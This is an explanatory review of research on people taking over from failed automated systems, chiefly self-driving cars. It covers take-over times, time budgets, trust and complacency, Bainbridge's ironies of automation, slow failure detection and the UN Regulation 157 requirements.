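# Human take-over of automated systems after failure: response delay and loss of trust

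## What happens when a person takes over from a failed automated system?

Many jobs that people used to do by hand now consist largely of supervising a machine. Autopilots hold aircraft on course, automatic controllers keep chemical processes at their set points, and some cars steer and brake for themselves on motorways. None of these systems works in every situation, so designers usually keep a person ready to take back control, which is called a take-over. After a failure, the person taking over tends to respond more slowly than someone who had already been doing the task by hand. The person also trusts the system less afterwards, and one failure often lowers trust much more than one success raises it.

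Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began with process plants and cockpits and turned to cars later. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. Its search starts at 2010 because the number of studies rose steeply from about then.

### One take-over, step by step

Suppose a car is driving itself through a freeway traffic jam while its driver watches a video, and a crash blocks the lane ahead. The software can follow traffic, but it cannot find a way round the wreckage. The car sounds a take-over request, a signal for the driver to resume control, and begins to slow down. The driver's time budget is the time between this request and the moment when the system can no longer handle the situation.

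The driver stops watching the video and looks up. She puts her hands on the wheel, perhaps before she has made sense of the scene. She has to see what is blocking the lane, check what is beside her and judge how fast the gap is closing. Then she decides to change lanes rather than brake, and turns the wheel.

Liang and colleagues describe the same sequence and measure take-over time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters usually define this input as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its range. Take-over time is typically a few seconds.

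The international standard ISO 21959 ends the take-over interval when manual driving starts. Some researchers take this to be the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel, or the moment the driver presses a button to switch off the automation. Liang and colleagues rejected this reading. Earlier experiments had found that the time people need to get physically ready varies little between situations, possibly because the movement is close to a reflex. If that is right, most of the variation comes from understanding the situation and deciding what to do, and a study that times only the physical movement will miss it.

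A person's first input after a failure can be fast but wrong. For example, a driver who swerves within a second and hits a car in the next lane still has a short take-over time. Researchers therefore also measure return-to-manual performance, which is how accurately and quickly the person does the task by hand once the automation has failed.

### Faults, limits and silence

The crash scene in this example was outside the driving system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions engineers design the system for, such as freeways in fair weather with clear lane markings. Nothing in the car had broken, so this was not a fault. An example of a fault is a radar sensor that stops working, so that the system can no longer detect objects reliably on a road it would normally handle.

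SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), the standard vocabulary for automated cars, reserves the term "system failure" for malfunctions, so a lane-keeping system that briefly loses track of the lane because of a known design limit has not failed. The psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) used the word more widely in a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*. He said automation can also "fail" when it acts in a way that the person did not expect because they understand its logic differently, and he included the automation-related crashes of the Boeing 737 Max in this group. The wider sense is more useful for studying take-overs because the person has to notice, understand and act whether or not the system has malfunctioned.

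Whether the system announces the failure makes a much bigger difference to the person. In SAE International's example of the faulty radar, the car issues a take-over request and keeps driving for several seconds as it slows. In a silent failure there is no alert, and the person must detect the problem unaided. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* lists several ways this can happen: a malfunction that also disables the system's self-monitoring, a limit that the self-monitoring does not cover, or an object that the system misclassifies or fails to classify. It gives the example of a 2016 Tesla crash in which the car's system did not identify a truck. Because a silent failure comes with no request, take-over time is measured from the failure itself and includes the time the person needs to notice it.

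A person can take a very long time to respond after an automated system fails. *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, describes how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Some failures are hard to miss even without an alert. If a tie rod, part of the steering linkage, breaks, the car pulls sharply to one side and the driver feels it. A faulty brake caliper that pulls the car slightly to the left whenever it brakes is less obvious, but a driver who is watching the lane will notice it. SAE International also gives the example of a mirror glass that falls out of its housing on the highway, which nobody expects the person on standby to notice.

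### What the driver is supposed to be doing

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (level 0) to a system that can drive anywhere a person could (level 5). The important boundary for take-overs is between levels 2 and 3.

At level 2 the car controls both steering and speed, but the person is still the driver and must constantly watch the road and the system, and correct the system when it goes wrong. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from a car-industry association, tells drivers to be ready to take control "with or without warning", so they have to expect that the system may fail without alerting them.

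At level 3 the car performs the entire driving task within its design domain, and the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may attend to something else but must respond when asked. SAE International calls this being receptive, and compares it to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. The person must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken tie rod, with or without a request. A level 3 system may manage to pull over if there is a clear shoulder, but its designers do not guarantee that. Systems at level 4 and above must always be able to reach what SAE's standard calls a minimal risk condition without human help, for instance by stopping at the roadside. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that the 2021 revision of the standard clarified the difference between levels 3 and 4, including the role of the fallback-ready user.

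These levels describe the role that designers assign to the person, and SAE International states explicitly that the person's actual conduct does not change it. A driver who stops watching the road at level 1 still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Engineers can therefore use the level to identify what the car's safety depends on, but they need experiments to find out whether people can perform their assigned role.

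### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something or someone will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as whether a person lets the car steer or switches the system off. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it, and reliance by recording what people do.

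Lee and See used a model from social psychology to link trust to reliance. In this model, beliefs about the system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the action. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to use.

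Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems as sources of answers, but relied more on the AI. Although they thought the experts knew more, social barriers put them off asking. A fall in trust ratings is therefore poor proof that people have stopped using a system. The students were explaining their own choices, with no machine to supervise and no emergency, so the interviews cannot show how a driver behaves.

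Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse, where people rely on automation in conditions it cannot handle, and distrust can lead to disuse, where they turn down automation that would have helped them. One person's trust may also follow changes in the system's capability, rising on an open freeway and falling in roadworks, while another's reflects only its long-run record. The second person's trust could be right on average but wrong when the system fails.

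A person is complacent if they check a system less often than its real failure rate and the consequences of missing a failure warrant. Wickens gives the example of a China Airlines aircraft that rolled over in flight after its crew failed to monitor engine thrust. A single missed failure does not prove complacency, because the right rate of checking for a very reliable system may be low, and someone who checks at that rate will still miss a failure now and then.

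### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the person in reserve is poorly placed to take over. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much as possible, but still leaves the operator with whatever was too hard to automate, including dealing with abnormal conditions. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

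Automation takes away the practice that operators need for manual control. Bainbridge's evidence on manual skill compared experienced and inexperienced operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few actions and the output moved smoothly to the target, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now control the process like a beginner. The operator also has to wait for the plant to react after each action, and when the reaction looks odd, cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the action was wrong. By the time the operator takes over, the process is probably already going wrong and needs more skill than usual.

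Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people seldom use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. An operator also needs a current picture of the process, and this takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to see what the plant was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly from automatic control doesn't have this time and acts on very little information.

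Bainbridge thought that watching an automated system and calling for help was the hardest job of all. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. And if a computer has the job because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. She called monitoring of this kind "an impossible task".

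Her remedies depended on how fast a failure develops. If a process can wait several minutes, the operator has time to work out the problem. If it fails within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic, and she thought nobody should build the process if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A silent failure in fast traffic looks like this second case. For failures between these extremes, thoroughly practised responses can give the operator more time. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, simulator training, though she conceded that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. It follows that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

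Most of this is reasoning, supported by a few studies. Bainbridge did not measure how much slower or clumsier a take-over becomes. The half-hour limit comes from displays on which almost nothing happens, so it may not apply to a driver on a busy road, who has plenty to look at.

### Too much trust, then too little

Bainbridge advised against artificially making failures more frequent to keep operators alert, because operators would then not trust the system.

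Her objection raises a puzzle, because people seem to trust automation too much before a failure, yet afterwards they seem to distrust it so much that they take back work it does well. As examples of too much trust, the crew of the *Royal Majesty* let a day go by, and Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew them into a crash. Lee and See also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers, which shows that people do turn down useful automation, but not that a failure was the cause. If both patterns hold for the same person, that person goes from trusting the system too much to trusting it too little within minutes.

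The contradiction may be only apparent. A driver may miss a silent failure because she was out of the loop, no longer following the road closely enough to resume driving at once, regardless of how much she trusted the car. A steep fall in trust may also be reasonable in someone who believed the system could not fail, since a single failure refutes that belief. Whether the fall is excessive depends on the system's actual reliability, which an experimenter can set in advance but a driver on the road seldom knows.

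## How long does a take-over take, and how much time are people given?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of take-over times, pooling 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and took over in response to a request or a critical event on the road. The paper accepted steering, braking or the press of a button as the end of the take-over, so it mixes both readings of the ISO 21959 definition, in which the take-over ends either when the driver is physically ready or at the first deliberate input.

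The average take-over time was 2.72 s. The studies reviewed by Liang and colleagues gave 520 mean times, from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, each the average for a group of people in one experimental condition. The review calls these "take-over cases", so the range is easy to mistake for the spread between individual drivers. Individual times must have varied more, because the slowest person in a group takes longer than the group's average.

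The longest and shortest take-over times come from very different tasks. Politis and colleagues (2018) gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and the drivers took 19.8 s on average. De Winter and colleagues (2016) had people brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, which took 0.87 s. An average across experiments like these depends on which tasks researchers chose as well as on how quickly drivers can respond.

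### What makes a take-over faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues analysed the times in three ways. First, they compared conditions within single experiments, such as drivers holding a tablet and drivers with empty hands. These comparisons can identify causes because everything else stayed the same, but each uses only 4 to 17 studies. Second, they correlated features of the experiments with all 520 mean times. This used far more data, but studies that differ in one feature usually differ in others. Third, they fitted a statistical model that gave each study its own baseline time and estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

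The results for take-over requests show why one method was not enough. Within experiments, drivers who received a request responded 0.58 s faster than drivers who did not. Across all studies, however, the average take-over time was longer with a request (2.75 s) than without one (2.40 s). This is probably because studies without a request mostly used level 2 automation, where drivers have to watch the road and are less often doing another task.

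The table lists the main differences within experiments. A plus sign means a slower response.

| What changed | Average difference in take-over time |
| --- | --- |
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the take-over | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
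| A second take-over instead of a first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of request each come from five experiments or fewer. Most of the 129 studies had the same people take over several times. Since people respond about a second faster the second time, 2.72 s probably underestimates how long a first take-over takes.

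The statistical model predicts the natural logarithm of the mean take-over time as a sum of effects, so each effect multiplies the time by a fixed factor. In the baseline case, a level 3 car sounds a request in an urgent situation with no other traffic while the driver does a visual task with empty hands, and the model predicts 2.15 s. The coefficient for a handheld device is 0.231, and e^0.231 is 1.26, so holding a device lengthens the take-over by 26%, to 2.71 s. Low urgency alone lengthens the baseline time by 59%, to 3.43 s. Applying both factors gives about 4.3 s, although the model has no term for their interaction.

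Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though some experiments compared groups with mean ages of about 20 and 70. The newer review by Liang and colleagues includes two experiments on age, with different results. Körber and colleagues (2016) found no significant difference between young and old drivers in urgent situations. Li and colleagues (2018) gave drivers something to read and a take-over request with little urgency, and older drivers took 4.33 s while younger drivers took 3.61 s. Age may matter more when drivers don't have to respond quickly, but two experiments are too few to tell.

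Purely mental tasks also made no consistent difference in the meta-analysis. In Körber's experiment, a phone conversation changed the mean take-over time by less than 0.4 s in either direction, while going from light to dense traffic added roughly a second. Drivers in dense traffic have more to look at before they can safely move.

A request needs sound or vibration because a driver who is looking at a screen can miss a purely visual signal. Further refinements to the signal help less. Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested seven combinations of signals on people who were watching a video. Mean times ranged from 1.88 s for a visual signal with vibration to 2.42 s for a visual signal alone, and adding sound to the fastest combination did not improve it. In the meta-analysis, requests that indicated where the hazard was had almost no effect on how quickly drivers responded, though they might still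 help drivers choose the right response. Zhang and colleagues concluded that training drivers and keeping handheld devices out of cars that may need an urgent take-over would help more than inventing new signals.

Liang and colleagues listed 23 factors that affect take-over time in their review, but did not recalculate the average. They found that experiments on the same factor often had settings too different to compare. They also drew on six earlier reviews, including one by McDonald and colleagues (2019) on models of driver behaviour, which likewise reported that the time budget affects both how fast and how well people take over. Nearly all the experiments used simulators. Road tests by four manufacturers produced mean times from 0.83 s to 3.10 s.

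### The slowest drivers

Averages are a poor basis for a safety margin because the drivers most likely to crash are the slow ones.

A car at 120 km/h covers 33.3 m every second, so it travels 91 m in the average take-over time of 2.72 s. If the car sounds a request 7 s before it would reach a stationary obstacle, the obstacle is 233 m away. If the car keeps its speed until the driver acts, a driver who responds in the average time has 143 m left and can stop by braking at about 3.9 m/s², which is firm but ordinary.

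Take-over times have a long tail, with most drivers clustered around two or three seconds and a few taking much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve, has this shape. Assume that individual times are lognormal with a mean of 2.7 s and a standard deviation of 1.35 s. Then:

- σ² = ln(1 + (1.35/2.7)²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472
- μ = ln(2.7) − σ²/2 = 0.882
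- 95th percentile = exp(μ + 1.645σ) ≈ 5.3 s

One driver in twenty takes longer than 5.3 s. A driver who takes 5.3 s has a little under 60 m left and would have to brake at about 9.5 m/s², close to a car's limit on a dry road. About 1.2% of drivers would not touch the controls within the 7 s available. If they had 10 s, the share would fall to about 0.13%.

These small percentages depend heavily on the assumed spread. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the standard deviation between drivers ranges from about a quarter to three-fifths of the mean, so assuming half the mean is plausible. But with a standard deviation of 1.0 s, the share of drivers who need more than 7 s drops from 1.2% to about 0.2%. The lognormal shape is also an assumption, since Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted group averages but did not test it on individuals.

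The slowest take-overs on real roads could also be slower than any measured in a laboratory. Experimenters usually exclude people who never respond from the average, and their alert volunteers may include no one comparable to a driver who has fallen asleep on a motorway. Zhang and colleagues therefore warned against using their data to estimate crash risk or to set a general rule for a safe time budget.

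### Drivers use some of the time they have

People can take far longer when there is no danger. Claims Journal (2017), an insurance trade publication, reported that Eriksson and Stanton found drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to resume control in non-critical conditions. The researchers argued that designers should accommodate this whole range instead of the average driver. Some of the delay must be voluntary, because drivers in urgent experiments seldom take more than a few seconds.

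In the best-known study, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers a time budget of either 5 s or 7 s at 120 km/h. Drivers took over in a mean of 2.10 s with the shorter budget and 2.89 s with the longer one. Clark and Feng (2017), Dogan and colleagues (2021), Huang and Pitts (2022), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024) also compared budgets, and Liang and colleagues collected the results.

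| Experiment | Time budgets (s) | Mean take-over times (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 |
| Clark and Feng | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| Huang and Pitts | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

In four of the six experiments, drivers clearly took longer to take over when they were given more time, but the increases were small compared with the extra time. When Wu and colleagues raised the time budget from 3 s to 15 s, the mean take-over time rose by 1 s.

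Part of the effect could come from how experimenters measure it. They can't record a take-over time longer than the budget, because by then the car has reached the obstacle. A short budget therefore cuts off the slowest responses and lowers the average even if nobody hurries. Under the lognormal assumption used above, a cut-off at 5 s instead of 7 s lowers the average by less than 0.2 s. Gold and colleagues found a difference of 0.79 s, so most of it needs another explanation. Some of the rest may arise because an obstacle is harder to make out at 233 m than at 167 m.

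Zhang and colleagues explained the rest with a distinction Summala (2000) drew for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before taking the wheel. This delay can be useful. In Gold's experiment, drivers given 5 s braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots than drivers given 7 s.

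Drivers' response time may depend more on how urgent the request sounds than on the hazard itself. *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, by Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, describes a test-track study for the US road safety agency. Drivers took 2.1 s to respond to an urgent alert when there was a threat outside the car and 2.3 s when there was none. They took 17 s when the alert began with a message to prepare for manual control and became more urgent in stages. The first message came with a countdown, which probably encouraged them to wait.

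Schwarz and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their simulator. The car gave three alerts, ten seconds apart, before a planned motorway exit. A few drivers took over after the first alert, but the largest group waited for the last and most urgent one and responded 22.4 s after the sequence began. An early warning therefore does not guarantee an early take-over. Drivers may still use the time to prepare, but measuring only their first input would not show this.

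### After the first input

A driver who has touched the controls is not yet driving normally. Schwarz and colleagues tested 20 people in a high-fidelity simulator at the University of Iowa that moves with the simulated car. While the car drove itself, they played a trivia quiz on a tablet, with a $15 bonus to encourage them. The car requested a take-over before events such as a work zone, missing lane markings, a sharp curve or a slow vehicle ahead. On average, people pressed the transfer button or the brake 4.13 s after the request.

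After this point, the researchers used an eye tracker to record how much of the time people looked at the road ahead, and in many cases this share took more than 20 s to return to normal. The small, rapid steering corrections that distraction tends to affect varied more between drivers during the first 30 s than afterwards. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that there may be a gap of 15 to 25 s between the physical take-over and normal driving, in which a driver could miss a new hazard. They cited similar results from Merat and colleagues (2014), who found that drivers needed about 15 s to regain control and up to 40 s to stabilise the car completely.

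The Iowa figure is probably too high for gaze recovery. The researchers averaged each person's gaze over the previous 17 s, so for a while after the take-over the average still included time spent looking at the tablet. Someone who looked up at once and kept watching the road would have appeared to recover slowly. The steering evidence does not obviously have this problem, but the drivers were also dealing with the work zone or the curve at the time. No one drove through the same events by hand for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the uneven steering came from the automation and how much from the road.

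Even so, the gap is long compared with the differences in the meta-analysis. A better alert may bring a driver's first input forward by half a second, but that helps little if the driver needs another ten seconds to understand the traffic.

### How much time is enough?

Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into two parts:

time budget = take-over time + take-over buffer

The take-over buffer is the time the driver has left to complete the manoeuvre after their first deliberate input. With a 7 s budget and the average take-over time of 2.72 s, the buffer is 4.28 s.

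Experimenters have tested time budgets from 2 s to 60 s. Liang and colleagues compare studies whose recommendations range from 5 s to 15 s. The most common budget in experiments is 7 s, which goes back to Gold and colleagues, though they found that drivers still had poor situation awareness with it. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found 7 s too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

Liang and colleagues estimated a good buffer by subtracting the typical take-over time in each of ten experiments from the time budget its experimenters recommended. The mean buffer was 6.00 s, more than twice the mean take-over time of 2.65 s. This figure depends a good deal on which budgets the experimenters tested. In eight of the ten experiments, they recommended the longest budget they tested, so an even longer one might have worked better. One experiment, in which Wu and colleagues recommended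 15 s, had a buffer of almost 12 s, and without it the mean falls to about 5.3 s.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a later experiment that studied the buffer directly. In a simulator, 57 drivers worked on a memory task while the car drove at 100 km/h. The car requested a take-over 7 s before it would reach a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to pass it. Each driver did this nine times, with three traffic densities and three versions of the memory task.

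Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more than 7 s. In denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. With a harder memory task they also came closer to a collision, but how sharply they braked or steered did not change significantly. Drivers who had 5 to 6 s left after their first input did best on most measures, and the researchers concluded that this is the most useful buffer.

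The experiment's design does not fully support that conclusion. Every driver had a budget of 7 s, so a buffer of 5 to 6 s means that the driver responded within 1 to 2 s. Drivers who responded quickly may have been more skilful or met an easier scene, so their results cannot show what extra time would do for a slow driver. The experiment also cannot show that the benefit levels off above 6 s, because much longer buffers could hardly occur.

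The drivers' stated preferences are more informative. Their preferred budget rose with their take-over time, roughly as 6.14 s plus 0.86 times the take-over time, so a driver with the average take-over time of 2.72 s would want about 8.5 s. Liang and colleagues proposed that the car should predict each driver's take-over time and add a buffer of 6.35 s if the prediction is 3 s or less, and 5.30 s if it is longer. The mean error relative to the drivers' preferences was 13% lower with this rule than with a fixed 7 s budget, but the researchers had derived the rule from the same preferences. Near the 3 s boundary, the rule also gives slower drivers less time than faster ones. A driver with a predicted take-over time of 2.9 s would get 9.25 s in total, while a driver with a predicted time of 3.1 s would get only 8.4 s.

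More time helps only if drivers start taking over early enough. Gaspar, Ahmad and colleagues found in *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* that drivers had to begin within a few seconds to succeed, even when they had longer. Gaspar found that windows of 7 to 7.5 s led to more successful transitions for conditional automation at low speed.

Very long time budgets carry a different risk. Huang and Pitts warned that drivers who see no reason for an early request may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it. Older drivers in an experiment by Yin and Pan (2020), however, preferred 45 s to 15 s. Their preference concerned comfort, which does not necessarily mean they would take over better with 45 s.

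### The legal minimum

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original text limited them to 60 km/h, but the amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. A supplement adopted in 2025 covered lane changes and the system's status after an engine start, among other changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025).

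The regulation calls the take-over request a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can mean stopping. The car must wait at least 10 s after the demand starts before beginning this manoeuvre, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. Mercedes-Benz also gives its drivers 10 s (Liang et al., 2025).

Ten seconds is longer than most time budgets in experiments and longer than the 8.5 s that a typical driver in the Delft simulator would want. It is shorter than the 15 to 25 s that Schwarz and colleagues thought drivers might need before driving normally again.

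The comparison with simulator time budgets is not quite fair, though, because the simulated car hits the obstacle when the time runs out, while the regulation requires the system to keep driving safely during the transition and deal with an imminent collision itself. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 m in ten seconds, so if a load falls off a lorry 100 m ahead, the driver cannot have ten seconds to respond and the car has to brake or swerve on its own.

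The regulation also requires built-in screens to stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the demand begins. This requirement does not apply to handheld phones, and handheld devices caused one of the longest delays in the meta-analysis.

The ten seconds start when the system demands a take-over. The system must check itself continuously for failures, but if it misses one, it issues no demand, and the time the driver has to respond depends only on conditions on the road.

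## Why are people slow to respond?

Curry and Gai (1976) divided the response to a failure into detecting that something is wrong, identifying what it is and correcting it. People detect a failure late if their attention is elsewhere. They identify it late if they have lost track of the situation, and they correct it badly if their manual skill has faded. Surprise can also delay someone who has already seen the problem.

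All of this assumes that a person who was watching the system responds more slowly than a person who was doing the task. Most experiments support the assumption, but some contradict it. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews research on failure detection since the 1960s, much of it with pilots. Kessel and Wickens (1978) had people keep a cursor on a moving target with a joystick, or watch while an automatic controller did it. When people noticed that the cursor had begun to respond differently, they pressed a trigger. Those who were steering noticed sooner and missed fewer changes. Kessel and Wickens suspected that the feel of the stick revealed the change, so they repeated the test with a stick that offered no resistance. People who were steering detected failures just as well as before.

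Ephrath and Curry (1977) found the opposite with 15 professional pilots, who landed a simulated aircraft without seeing the runway. The pilots took longer to detect failures in the part of the flying they were doing by hand, and those were the only failures they missed. To reconcile the results, Rouse (1981) suggested that controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use the cues. Steering a cursor meets both conditions, but landing blind in gusty wind probably leaves little attention to spare.

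Ordinary driving seems closer to the cursor task. In the simulator experiment in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, and came closer to a collision, when the car was steering than when they steered themselves. Automation had no consistent effect on when they first looked at the hazard, so at least part of the delay came after they had looked.

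### Noticing the failure

People can still take a long time to respond when other work takes up their attention. Parasuraman and colleagues (1996) gave people a tracking task and a fuel-management task to do by hand, along with an engine display to check. People who checked the engine themselves detected 70% of its malfunctions. When an automated system did the checking and people only supervised it, they detected less than 40%, and pilots in the same role detected less than 60%.

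An audible take-over request can alert people to a failure, but when a system fails silently, the only evidence is its own behaviour, which sometimes hardly changes. Vreuls and colleagues (1968) simulated autopilot failures during landing approaches. In some, the autopilot slowly tilted the aircraft by a quarter of a degree per second. In others, it stopped controlling the aircraft, so nothing obvious happened at first. Pilots missed 39 of the 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped, but only 5 of the 216 slow tilts. Without a warning light, they took 15.7 s on average to detect that the autopilot had stopped and 7.2 s to detect a tilt.

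Beringer and Harris (1997) tested 24 pilots on a wider range of failures.

| Failure | Fastest and slowest response (s) |
| --- | --- |
| Aircraft rolls at 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| Nose pitches down rapidly | 3.6 to 15.8 |
| Nose pitches slowly, at 0.2 degrees per second | 0.3 to 73.7 |
| Attitude indicator drifts slowly | 12.7 to 263 |

The 0.3 s response to the slow pitch was probably luck, since the nose had moved less than a tenth of a degree. The slowest responses are more informative. One pilot took more than four minutes to react to the drifting attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level.

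Slow failures are hard to catch because the error takes longer to grow large enough to notice. Suppose a pilot recognises a problem once the aircraft is 3 degrees off its intended attitude. A failure that moves the aircraft by 12 degrees per second reaches that point in 0.25 s, while one that moves it by 0.2 degrees per second takes 15 s. If the pilot looks at the instrument only every 10 s, waiting for the next look adds 5 s on average. The 3 degrees and the 10 s are assumptions, but the time to notice depends on how fast the error grows and how often the person looks.

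Thinking about something else also delays detection. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes a simulator experiment in which drivers supervised a car through bends with their hands resting on the wheel. They took longer to respond when the steering error was small, and longer still when they were also counting sounds. Purely mental tasks made no consistent difference to take-over time in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, but in most of its experiments drivers received a request to take over, so they did not have to detect the failure themselves.

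Vreuls's pilots missed fewer failures when they had a warning light. For failures that the system cannot detect, a car can still remind drivers to keep watching. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested such reminders in three experiments with 106 Volvo employees on a track in Sweden. In the first, 30 people supervised a car that drove itself for half an hour without reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 s at a time, and one was asleep at the end. In the second, the car displayed a warning when drivers looked away for too long, and none of the 16 drivers looked away for more than 8 s. These drivers had also read clearer instructions about their role, which may explain part of the difference.

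### Losing track of the situation

A driver who looks up in time may still not understand the scene. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A person who is out of the loop has lost some of this knowledge and has to rebuild it before choosing what to do.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether this loss makes people slower. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. They compared five levels of control:

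- The person decided without help.
- The system made recommendations and the person decided.
- The system chose and acted if the person agreed.
- The system chose and acted unless the person objected.
- The system decided and acted alone.

After the expert system failed, people had to decide for themselves. They took longer if the system had previously been in full control than if they had been working by hand. Intermediate levels of automation slowed them less than full automation did. Situation awareness was also low in the conditions where decisions were slow. Workload did not vary with the level of automation, so overload is an unlikely explanation.

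Endsley and Kiris considered several reasons for the loss of awareness, including lapses in attention and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route has to weigh the distances and risks, while someone watching a program choose can read the same information without using it. Wickens connects this with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given.

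Endsley and Kiris varied the level of automation, and awareness and decision time changed together. This is stronger evidence that automation affects both than that low awareness slows decisions. People might have decided slowly because they had got used to leaving decisions to the system, in which case low awareness would be another effect of automation rather than the cause of the delay.

Active drivers may also have an advantage because turning the wheel helps them predict where the car is about to go. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that people looked further ahead along the road when the car was steering, and suggests that they did so to make up for losing this prediction. The experiment did not test this hypothesis separately.

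*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 take-overs by 57 drivers, apparently in the same simulator experiment that tested the take-over buffer. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses and rated their awareness after each take-over. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict each driver's performance, first from age, experience and driving style alone, and then with the measures of awareness added.

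Drivers with higher awareness responded faster, particularly in their reflexive responses. This doesn't quite fit the out-of-the-loop account, which implies that awareness should matter most for deliberate decisions. Some of the pattern may arise because drivers who had just reacted quickly rated their awareness higher. Spare capacity, which is the driver's ability minus the demands of the task, mattered more than awareness for the quality of the take-over. A driver can understand a busy scene well and still find the lane change difficult.

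### Working out what has broken

A person can understand the situation without knowing what is wrong with the machine. A pilot, for example, may know the aircraft's exact height and speed but not whether the autopilot, a sensor or the trim has failed. In Vreuls's experiment, some pilots who had noticed a failure thought it affected a different axis of the aircraft's motion, or switched off the wrong part of the autopilot. Others switched off the whole autopilot, including the parts that still worked.

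Diagnosis takes longer still when there are several problems. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) had 39 maritime studies students supervise a simulated ship's systems, where some of the alarms were false. False alarms made the students check the systems more often. They also made the students take longer to solve problems, partly because the students worked through them one after another.

In a second experiment, Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 students one of two diagnostic aids. One diagnosed each fault automatically. The other gave the same advice, but only after students entered readings from the affected system. Students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. Making people take part in a diagnosis seems to help, though it takes time that a driver may not have.

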